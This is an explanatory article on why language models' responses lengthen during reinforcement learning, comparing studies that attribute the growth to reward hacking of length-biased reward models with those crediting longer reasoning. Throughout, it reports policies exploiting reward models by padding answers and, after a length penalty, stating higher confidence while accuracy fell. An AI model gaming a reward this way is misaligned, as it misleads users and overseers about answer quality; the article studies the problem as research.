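# Response length growth in reinforcement learning: reward hacking or better reasoning?

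## How models are trained on rewards, and why length became a question

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output. The model produces something, a scoring procedure grades it, and an update makes well-graded output more likely. Developers apply it to language models after the first, much larger stage of training on text. They use it to produce answers that people prefer or to improve results on problems with a checkable solution, such as those in mathematics and programming. In both uses, responses often grow longer as the reward rises, and researchers disagree about why.

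When reward and response length rise together, the rise can mean different things in different training runs. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a model to answer questions with a reward learned from human preferences. Reward went up, and the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 (a token is a word or a piece of one). They traced nearly all of the reward gain to length itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's paper on its reasoning models, describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero whose reward depended on correct final answers. Its responses also lengthened throughout training, while its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model got more answers right, but that alone doesn't show that the extra tokens were the cause.

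### Policies, reward models and checkers

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the prompt and everything written so far, then the software samples one and adds it to the input for the next step. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it writes response y to prompt x. The response ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length cap. Because the end token is sampled like any other, training can make it more or less likely at any point in a response.

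In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grade comes from a second network, the reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began with a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They showed labellers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then gave the fine-tuned model an output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and summary y, and trained the model to predict the labellers' choices.

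The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, as Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) note in *WebGPT*, a project that trained a model to answer questions with the help of a web browser. If y⁺ is the summary that the labeller chose and y⁻ the other one, the training loss for a comparison is

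loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss shrinks as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one, regardless of why the labeller chose it. If labellers picked the longer text more often than not, even for good reasons, a reward model can lower its loss somewhat just by scoring longer texts higher. A tendency to favour longer or shorter responses regardless of content is called a length bias.

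Stiennon and colleagues did not train the policy on r alone. Their full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is the fine-tuned model as it stood before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, hence the name KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing. It also keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model learned its scores, and that second purpose matters more for the question of length.

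The penalty guards against reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced a case of this by training several policies against an early version of their reward model, with penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation, labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions until the two were negatively correlated.

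A verifiable reward comes from a rule or program that checks the result, not from a learned judge. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the checker compared the final answer to a mathematics problem, written in a set format, with the known answer, and ran code against test cases. A second, equally weighted reward covered formatting. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) add that a rule-based check stays accurate when the policy drifts from its starting point, so the KL penalty can be removed, which saves the memory and computation used by the reference model. DeepSeek still kept a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001.

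### Sampling, scoring and updating with PPO and GRPO

Training repeats a loop in which the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model or checker scores them, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the policy's weights. The two algorithms relevant here, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they determine whether a score is good.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm in both the summarisation work and WebGPT. In the summarisation work the reward model scores only the complete response. A raw score is hard to use, since an easy prompt may earn a high one for mediocre work, so PPO trains a further network, the value model, to estimate from the text so far what reward to expect. From these estimates and the reward that actually arrives, the algorithm computes an advantage Âₜ for each token t: how much better or worse things went than expected. A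 positive advantage makes the token more likely in future, a negative one less likely. With ρₜ for the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the sum over tokens of

min[ρₜ Âₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ]

The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once an update has moved a token's probability that far in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. WebGPT used ε = 0.2, so this limit is reached when the probability has changed by about 20%.

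Reinforcement learning often discounts rewards that arrive late, which would make a long response worth less than a short one with the same score. Stiennon and colleagues removed this discount by setting the discount factor to 1, so a reward after forty tokens counted as much as a reward after twenty. A policy trained this way will write more whenever the extra text raises the score by more than it raises the KL penalty.

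Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the group's own scores serve as the expectation. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If the policy tries a problem four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the problem in that round. This is one reason to draw many samples. DeepSeek drew 16 for each question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because the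 advantage is meaningful only relative to the other responses in the group. It also notes that standard GRPO puts the KL term in the loss, whereas the PPO recipe above subtracts it from the reward.

When there is a single reward for the final result, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely, along with the step that solved the problem. The difference between them may show up over many samples, since solutions without the detour also succeed, but it can't be detected from a single update. A rising reward is therefore little evidence of which tokens contributed to it.

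### The length of the answer and the length of the reasoning

"Response length" can mean either the length of the answer that a user reads or the length of the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer.

The summaries that Stiennon and colleagues trained models to write contained only an answer, with no separate reasoning, and so did the responses in the study by Singhal and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a template with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the part after the reasoning gave only the final answer, so the growth in that model's response length was almost entirely growth in reasoning. This differs from growth in the length of a chatbot's replies, and the two need not have the same cause.

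Extra text also serves different purposes in an answer and in a chain of thought. In an answer, it can help by covering more of what the reader wanted to know, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that length may be a legitimate feature to optimise. In a chain of thought, which doesn't need to please a reader, extra text helps if it makes the final answer more likely to be correct. It can do this because each token the model writes becomes input to everything after it, so the model can build on intermediate results and catch mistakes before it settles on an answer. Padding, meaning added tokens that improve neither the content of an answer nor its chance of being correct, can occur in both places. It wastes the reader's time in an answer and mostly computation in a chain of thought.

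Rewards can treat the reasoning and the final answer separately. When DeepSeek trained the later model DeepSeek-R1 on general requests, the reward model for helpfulness evaluated only the final summary, while the one for safety evaluated the reasoning as well. A length bias in the helpfulness model could therefore directly affect only the final summary.

### Three explanations for the growth

Responses may grow longer during training because the reward gives longer answers higher scores, regardless of what the added text contributes. Singhal and colleagues concluded in 2023 that this happens in RLHF. Responses may also grow because the task needs more reasoning, so that longer chains of thought reach correct answers more often, which is how DeepSeek interprets the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A third possible cause is the loss calculation, which can favour longer responses because of how it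 averages over tokens. Liu and colleagues found this fault in GRPO, which divides by response length. Length growth that comes only from the loss calculation is called a loss artefact.

These explanations can all apply to the same training run because they concern different parts of it. A reward that favours length acts when responses are scored, a loss artefact acts when the model is updated, and the need for reasoning comes from the problems themselves. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training shows how the three could combine. It lasted 1,700 steps and mixed rule-checked problems in mathematics, code and logic with general requests, for which reward models supplied the score during the final 400 steps. The same weights produced every response. In such a run, hard problems could lengthen the reasoning while a biased reward model lengthened the answers, and the averaging in the loss could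 affect both.

DeepSeek evidently took the first of these dangers seriously, since it matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the data for its helpfulness model. It also reports that more training steps on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking. Switching algorithms wouldn't isolate the causes either, because Liu and colleagues found that popular open-source PPO programs also divide by response length. An average length curve combines the effects of all these causes. Separating them requires comparisons between responses of equal length, experiments that change only length, and measurements of what individual parts of a response contribute.

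### Early observations, 2020 and 2021

Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the influence of length in their summarisation work by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries ran to between 24 and 48 tokens. Their policies still learned to write longer summaries than the references, which the researchers attributed to labellers preferring longer summaries within that limit. To measure the effect of length, they fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, using the identity of each policy and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths as inputs. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates how often each policy would win at equal length. This adjustment lowered the human-feedback models' win rate against the reference summaries by about five percentage points, but the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time. Length explained roughly a third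 of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained only on human-written summaries.

They also found that the reward model favoured longer summaries. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other labellers and the reward model then compared each edited version with the original. When the edit made a summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model chose the edited version about as often as people did (89.2% against 88.6%). When the edit made it shorter, the reward model chose it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. A table in the paper's appendix gives these last two figures as 66.0% and 76.2%.

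There is less evidence of length growth in WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues list it among the earlier works that noticed longer outputs after RLHF, but the paper concentrates on preference rates and reward-model scores and does not report growth in answer length. Its instructions to labellers suggest how longer answers might have earned higher rewards. Nakano and colleagues gave labellers a rough order of priority that placed additional helpful information above the absence of irrelevant information, except in extreme cases. Reinforcement learning was also a minor part of the project. The best results came from sampling 64 answers and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest, and the main evaluation left out reinforcement learning.

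Singhal and colleagues write that earlier work "largely dismissed" length growth "as an artifact of PPO", a side effect of the training algorithm. Their reading of half a dozen papers fits the summarisation study badly, because Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect, corrected for it and reported the reward model's bias. They did not, however, treat length as a possible main source of the reward gain. The WebGPT team released 19,578 of its human comparisons, which provided data for testing that idea. Singhal and colleagues used them to train the reward model for the question-answering run in which answers more than doubled in length.

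## First view: longer answers exploit a reward that pays for length

If a reward model scores longer answers higher regardless of their content, reinforcement learning will produce longer answers, and a rising reward will be poor evidence that the answers are better. Singhal and colleagues made the fullest case that this happens in RLHF. They used models small enough to train many times, so they could change one part of the process after another and see whether answers stopped getting longer.

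Their policies and reward models were versions of Llama-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. They trained a separate policy and reward model on each of three preference datasets, chosen partly because the labels came from different sources. WebGPT contains human judgements of long-form answers. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes is labelled as preferred. RLCD contains conversations with synthetic labels. A model wrote both replies, and the prompt for the worse one asked for something unhelpful. PPO more than doubled the length of answers on WebGPT, and it lengthened the average answer from 203 tokens to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

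The answers had also improved by a common measure, the win rate against the starting model. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared 500 answers per dataset with the starting model's. They preferred the PPO policy's answer 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack, and 63% on RLCD. Taken alone, these figures could mean that the extra length was a harmless by-product of better answers.

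### Comparing rewards at equal length

To find out how much of the reward gain depended on length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs of the starting model and the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the policy's. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more outputs. They call the result the non-length reward gain (NRG):

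NRG = Σ_b (n_b / n) × (mean PPO reward in bucket b − mean starting reward in bucket b)

Here n_b is the number of outputs from both models in bucket b, and n is the total number of outputs. NRG divided by the total reward gain is the share of the gain that remains at equal length.

An invented example shows how the average reward can rise much more than the reward for answers of a given length. Suppose the starting model writes eight short answers that score 1 and two long ones that score 3. After training, it writes two short answers that score 1.2 and eight long ones that score 3.2. The average reward doubles, from 1.4 to 2.8, but answers of a given length score only 0.2 higher. The non-length share of the gain is 0.2 divided by 1.4, or about 14%.

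In the actual runs, the share was 2.0% on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The WebGPT reward rose by 0.82 points, but only 0.02 points of that remained within the buckets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack differs because its starting answers were already close to the length limit, with little room to grow, and because technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

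### A reward for length alone

The next experiment removed the reward model altogether. In its place, Singhal and colleagues used a formula that depends only on the number of tokens in the answer:

r(y) = 1 − |len(y) / L − 1|

The score peaks at 1 when the answer has exactly L tokens and falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. They set the target L to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and tried the formula with and without the KL penalty. As a cruder baseline, they drew eight answers from the untrained starting model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's average length and its win rate against an ordinary answer from the starting model.

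| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| PPO with the learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

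A reward formula that doesn't depend on the question or on whether the answer is true did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. If the policies had learned much about good answers beyond length from the learned rewards, ordinary PPO should have done clearly better.

The WebGPT column also gives a rough idea of how much of the added text was padding. Ordinary PPO produced 112 more tokens per answer than the length-only policy. Those tokens raised the reward model's score considerably, but they raised the win rate with simulated annotators by only two percentage points. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may be biased towards length, but that bias would have helped the longer answers.

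### How preference data produces the bias

The labels in all three datasets lean slightly towards longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models learned a far stronger bias towards length. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

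This happened partly because the reward models learned little besides length. The one for WebGPT predicted the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, less than six percentage points better than the length rule. To see what the models were learning, Singhal and colleagues followed each training pair over several passes through the data and recorded the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero. When it was large, the answer the model scored higher was usually the longer one, whether or not it was the preferred one. Length was much easier to learn from these labels than quality, so it accounted for much of the variation in the scores. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only marginally more accurate.

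The Bradley-Terry loss determines how large a preference for length the labels alone would justify. Imagine a reward model that can tell only which of two answers is longer, and suppose labellers prefer the longer one in a share p of pairs. Its best strategy is to give the longer answer a lead m such that σ(m) = p, which means

m = log[p / (1 − p)]

The lead is about 0.23 points for WebGPT's 55.7% and about 0.54 points for RLCD's 63.1%. Either would be a mild and sensible adjustment if the model only had to predict labels.

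Reinforcement learning puts the same scores to a different use, because the policy controls how long its answers are. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard result about the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp[r(x, y) / β]

Suppose the reward contains a term a × len(y), so that each token adds a points. The best policy then multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp[a × len(y) / β]. On WebGPT, 0.82 points of reward over 130 extra tokens comes to about 0.006 points per token, and the penalty coefficient β was 0.04. At those values, if two responses are equally good but one is ten tokens longer, the best policy multiplies the longer one's starting probability by a factor between four and five times as large. The actual runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps and may not have reached this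 optimum, but the calculation shows how a slight preference for longer answers in the labels can steadily push the policy towards length.

Two smaller experiments in the appendix to Singhal and colleagues' paper support this account. One used a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores fell slightly with length (a correlation of about −0.3). PPO on that reward didn't lengthen the answers, so PPO can't be the whole cause. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the same preference data as the main PPO runs but without a separate reward model. Answers still grew, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

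### Attempts to stop the growth

If the reward causes responses to grow longer, changes to PPO should slow the growth but not stop it, while changes to the reward model might reverse it. The interventions Singhal and colleagues tried mostly fit that pattern.

In PPO, they tripled the KL coefficient, rescaled rewards by their running mean and spread, subtracted a penalty for length, and replaced overlong outputs with others from the same batch. Whenever training worked, answers still ended up longer than the starting model's, and the reward was always lower than under ordinary PPO. Training often failed, however. The reward didn't rise on WebGPT and Stack with the length penalty, or on Stack and RLCD when overlong outputs were replaced. When length was restricted, PPO had trouble raising the reward in other ways.

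The shorter answers were not always worse. On WebGPT, reward scaling cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and annotators preferred these answers to ordinary PPO's 49% of the time. Replacing overlong outputs cut the average to 127 tokens, with a win rate of 48%. Neither win rate differs significantly from 50%, so removing almost half of the text did not make the answers detectably worse. On Stack and RLCD, the same kinds of change did make the answers worse, with win rates between 41% and 46%.

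The simplest remedy on the reward side was to balance the data. For every size of length difference, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. This worked best on Stack, where the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. The annotators preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time, so in this case preventing the growth in length also improved the answers.

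Balancing worked less well elsewhere. On WebGPT it removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though the balanced data no longer favored longer answers. Singhal and colleagues also added training pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question. This preserved accuracy and roughly halved the WebGPT correlation, to 0.35. The resulting policy matched ordinary PPO on WebGPT with answers of 139 tokens, beat it on Stack at an unchanged length, and lost to it on RLCD with longer answers. None of the remedies worked on all three datasets.

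### Length and content are hard to separate

The 2.0% figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks. On WebGPT and Stack, standard PPO outputs barely overlapped in length with the starting model's, so the comparison depends on unusually long starting answers and unusually short trained ones. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis on policies trained with the stronger KL penalty, whose WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens. The non-length share was 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. These comparisons use more outputs, although the total WebGPT gain was only 0.20 points. For WebGPT and RLCD, it is safer to say that length accounts for most of the gain than to give an exact percentage.

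The experimental settings may also explain part of the WebGPT growth. According to the appendix, PPO training limited answers on this dataset to 156 tokens, while testing allowed 256. The average test answer, at 230 tokens, was therefore well over the longest length that could have earned a reward in training. The policy may partly have learned to avoid stopping, and then kept generating text when the limit was raised.

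A deeper problem with non-length reward gain is that it counts any improvement that comes with length as an effect of length. If a longer answer scores higher because it explains more, the whole improvement counts as a shift between length buckets. In the sample outputs, answers grow longer both with and without better content. Asked which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a long paragraph on why the other options were wrong. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory. The trained policy wrote several sentences of loosely related possibilities and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

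Length can't explain the success of the length-only policy either. On WebGPT, its answers were shorter than the longest-of-eight samples (118 tokens against 141) but won more comparisons with the starting model (56% against 48%). The same was true on RLCD, where its answers were 98 tokens against 117 and won 64% against 52%, so training on length had changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive or rambling text is improbable under the starting model and so incurs a larger penalty, which may lead the policy to write more by describing things more fully. The runs without the penalty fit this idea on WebGPT and RLCD, where answers grew much longer and won less often. A simpler possibility is that the longest of eight random samples is often one that went wrong.

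The first view is right that the policies picked up little from the learned rewards except to write more, since a length formula had the same effect. Its claim that the added text was padding is well supported for the second hundred tokens on WebGPT but poorly supported for the first twenty or so.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Llama-7B is an old model, and a better base model might have learned more from the same labels. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained ordinary reward models from two newer ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They used human preference data published by Anthropic, in which labellers preferred the longer answer in 58% of test pairs. The Qwen-based model picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time when it was longer and 56.9% when it was shorter. The Gemma-based model picked it 80.9% and 47.6% of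 the time, so it did worse than chance when labellers preferred the shorter answer.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve relating reward to length. The reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. They used this curve to retrain the reward model so that its scores no longer followed the part that length could predict. The gap between the two accuracies narrowed to 73.6% against 65.7% for the Qwen-based model, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. They then used each reward model to label pairs for DPO. The policy trained on the corrected labels averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 for the policy trained on the uncorrected ones. Although GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, it preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's 67.3% of the time with corrected labels, up from 61.7% with uncorrected ones.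 Even so, Zhao and colleagues doubt that an ideal reward would be completely unrelated to length, because people often value detail and sometimes ask for it.

Other reward models show little of the bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested three on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. FsfairX, a 2024 model built on Llama 3, picked the better answer 95.1% of the time when it was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 96.7% and 95.7%. A model with only two billion parameters had just as small a gap, at 89.9% and 89.3%, so size isn't the deciding factor.

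Reward models with balanced accuracy still led to longer answers. When Shinoda and colleagues used these reward models to label data for DPO, a Llama 3 model's responses grew from 1,968 characters to 2,368 with FsfairX, 2,193 with the small balanced model and 2,201 with the 70-billion-parameter one. The extra growth with FsfairX looks like length bias. The growth with the other two could be a real preference for fuller answers, a weaker bias that the benchmark doesn't detect, or an effect of DPO itself.

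The most detailed audit is *One Bias After Another*, in which Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, four at or near the top of a current leaderboard and an older one based on DeBERTa. For grade-school mathematics problems, they collected a wrong solution and a correct one of similar length, then had a language model rewrite the correct one to be two to three times longer. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often at either length. The last column below comes from a separate test on open-ended prompts and gives the correlation between length and reward among 64 answers to the same prompt.

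| Reward model | Concise correct solution ranked above wrong one | Verbose correct solution ranked above wrong one | Length-reward correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.168 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.065 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.088 |

The DeBERTa model has an extreme form of the usual bias toward longer answers. It failed to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of equal length, but it usually ranked the correct solution higher when that solution was longer. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction in its internal activations that corresponds to verbosity, its accuracy on the verbose solutions fell to 46.6%, which shows that its earlier accuracy on them had come entirely from length.

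The four newer models err in the opposite direction. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and the models penalize verbosity so heavily that they often score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Some deduction is fair, since many readers would also dislike a solution deliberately padded to 477 words, but ranking it below a wrong answer is an error. Removing the verbosity direction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%.

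On open-ended prompts, the newer models still give slightly higher scores to longer answers, apart from the AllenAI model. Their correlations are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured with a similar method but different prompts and different models writing the answers. Pooling answers to many prompts raises the newer models' correlations to between 0.27 and 0.47, but some of that increase could arise because certain questions call for long answers and also tend to receive good ones. PPO and GRPO compare an answer's reward with the reward the policy could expect on the same prompt, so the smaller within-prompt correlations matter more for training. On this evidence, leading reward models still favor longer open-ended answers, but much less than those of 2023 did.

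Correcting the remaining length bias risks overcorrecting. One published method uses many prompts to estimate how much of the reward is due to length, then subtracts that amount. Fein and colleagues found that it almost eliminated the pooled correlation between length and reward on open-ended prompts, but left all four newer models favouring shorter answers when answers to the same prompt were compared. Shinoda and colleagues applied the method to FsfairX on a benchmark that varies the style of the answers, and it largely replaced a bias towards elaborate answers with a bias towards plainer ones. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% where the better answer was the plainer one, and fell from 88.4% to 59.6% where it was the more elaborate one.

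Lamparth and colleagues tested a length correction during training by running GRPO on a small Llama model with the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model from the audit and subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest setting, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither TriviaQA accuracy nor stated confidence.

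They argue that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because these take up words, and that the reward model already scores confident answers higher. They call this bias substitution, meaning that the pressure to exploit the reward moves from one feature to another. This explains the overconfidence better than it explains the wrong answers. A simpler explanation for the lost accuracy is that some of the missing 34 tokens had been helping the model to answer. Both explanations imply that the penalty removed more than padding.

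Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to establish that a correction had removed one bias without creating another. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can establish this, because the same corrected reward can improve one starting policy and damage another. They propose optimising against the corrected reward and then measuring the accuracy, confidence and flattery of the answers as well as their length.

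## Second view: longer reasoning is what raises accuracy

When a program computes the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one, the reward has no length bias for a policy to exploit. Responses still grow under such rewards, often far more than they did under RLHF. Several developers of reasoning models argue that this happens because longer reasoning gets more answers right, so training on correctness favours it.

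### How extra tokens can help

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. If the model has to answer immediately, the whole calculation must fit into one pass through that stack. If it writes some reasoning first, each pass can use the tokens written by earlier passes. Each token therefore adds a step of serial computation, meaning work that has to wait for earlier results. If a problem requires tripling a number and subtracting four, twelve times over, each step needs the result of the previous one. A model that writes down every value has only one easy step to do at a time.

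The values a model writes out also serve as storage for later steps, so longer reasoning can help. Additional text doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, because tokens that carry no information forward, such as a sentence the model has already written twice, add forward passes but little useful computation.

A longer trace also leaves room for checks and second attempts. An intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to add up the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squared the equation twice and arrived at

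x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

Squaring can introduce false solutions, and only one of the four roots of this equation, (√(4a − 3) − 1) / 2, satisfies the original equation. Substituting the roots back in shows this. Without that check, a solver could easily answer zero, because the equation has no x³ term and its four roots therefore add up to zero. The model stopped and started again from the first line. The extract in *DeepSeek-R1* ends before the final answer, so it shows a check but not whether the check worked.

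### What a correctness reward does to length

A verifiable reward gives a correct answer the same score whether it took 500 tokens or 5,000, but training can still favor length if longer reasoning is correct more often. Suppose a policy writes short and long chains of thought equally often for some problem, and the short ones are right 40% of the time and the long ones 60%. The mean reward and its standard deviation are both 0.5. Under GRPO, the long chains then get an average advantage of +0.2 and the short ones −0.2, so training makes long chains more common. If both kinds were right half the time, both average advantages would be zero and the reward would favor neither.

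When responses grow longer under a verifiable reward, and the loss calculation isn't the cause, the growth is some evidence that longer chains succeeded more often. It is weaker evidence that they succeeded because of the added tokens. The longer chains may have used a better method that takes more words, some of them padding.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and MiniMax-M1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions. The paper's curves for accuracy and response length both rise over the run, but the accuracy curve is for the AIME and the length curve is for the training questions.

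Liu and colleagues gave the same 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, to DeepSeek-R1-Zero and to the base model it came from. Correct responses averaged 621 characters before reinforcement learning and 4,965 after it, while incorrect ones went from 1,039 to 8,206, so both grew about eightfold. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved most of the problems the base model had got wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that incorrect responses are longer because hard questions both require more reasoning and produce more errors. An artefact of the loss function may also have contributed, since Dr. GRPO, their corrected version of the algorithm, stopped incorrect responses from growing steadily longer in other runs.

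DeepSeek came close to running an experiment on response length when it doubled R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of training. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, and DeepSeek attributes both jumps to the change. This fits the second view well, because a response that hits the limit before reaching an answer gets no reward for correctness, however good its reasoning. But DeepSeek doesn't report a parallel run that kept the old limit, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The jump is also in tension with the paper's claim that the growth in the model's thinking time came solely from "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

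The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), contains the same curves. It also reports that the later model, DeepSeek-R1, uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones but still sometimes overthinks simple questions. At least some of its reasoning is therefore longer than the problem requires.

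*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that accuracy and length rose together in a 456-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 68% to 80% during reinforcement learning. Average responses to AIME problems, and to programming problems in the LiveCodeBench test set, passed 20,000 tokens. MiniMax cites the strong correlation between the gains in accuracy and length as a reason to train for still longer reasoning. But any two quantities that rise steadily over a training run will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

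MiniMax then raised the limit from 40,000 tokens to 80,000 in stages. The resulting model did better than the 40,000-token version on most tests. It scored 2.7 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME (86.0% compared with 83.3%), 2.7 higher on LiveCodeBench and 6.7 higher on a set of logic puzzles, but 4.3 points lower on a test of retail customer service. This comparison can't isolate the effect of length either, because MiniMax also trained the 80,000-token model for longer and removed the easier problems from its data.

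Late in training at each length limit, the ends of responses also became garbled, and this text could not have helped accuracy. MiniMax traced the problem to wrong responses, which lengthened much faster than right ones and so reached the limit sooner. It blamed an imbalance in the loss. It also found that complex prompts could send the model into long repetitive loops, so it now cuts off a response once 3,000 tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99.

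The reward in *MiniMax-M1* also didn't come entirely from rules. Training began with problems that a program could check, then gradually added general tasks scored by reward models, which MiniMax found had a length bias. Testing these models beforehand often failed to prevent the problem, so MiniMax monitored length during training and recalibrated them when the policy began to exploit them. This bias may have had little to do with the growth in length on AIME problems, but it can't be ruled out as a cause because the run mixed both kinds of reward.

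### Magistral's length direction

*Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's paper on its first reasoning models, makes the stronger claim that longer responses are "the main resource" behind the improvement. It supports this with an analysis of the model's weights.

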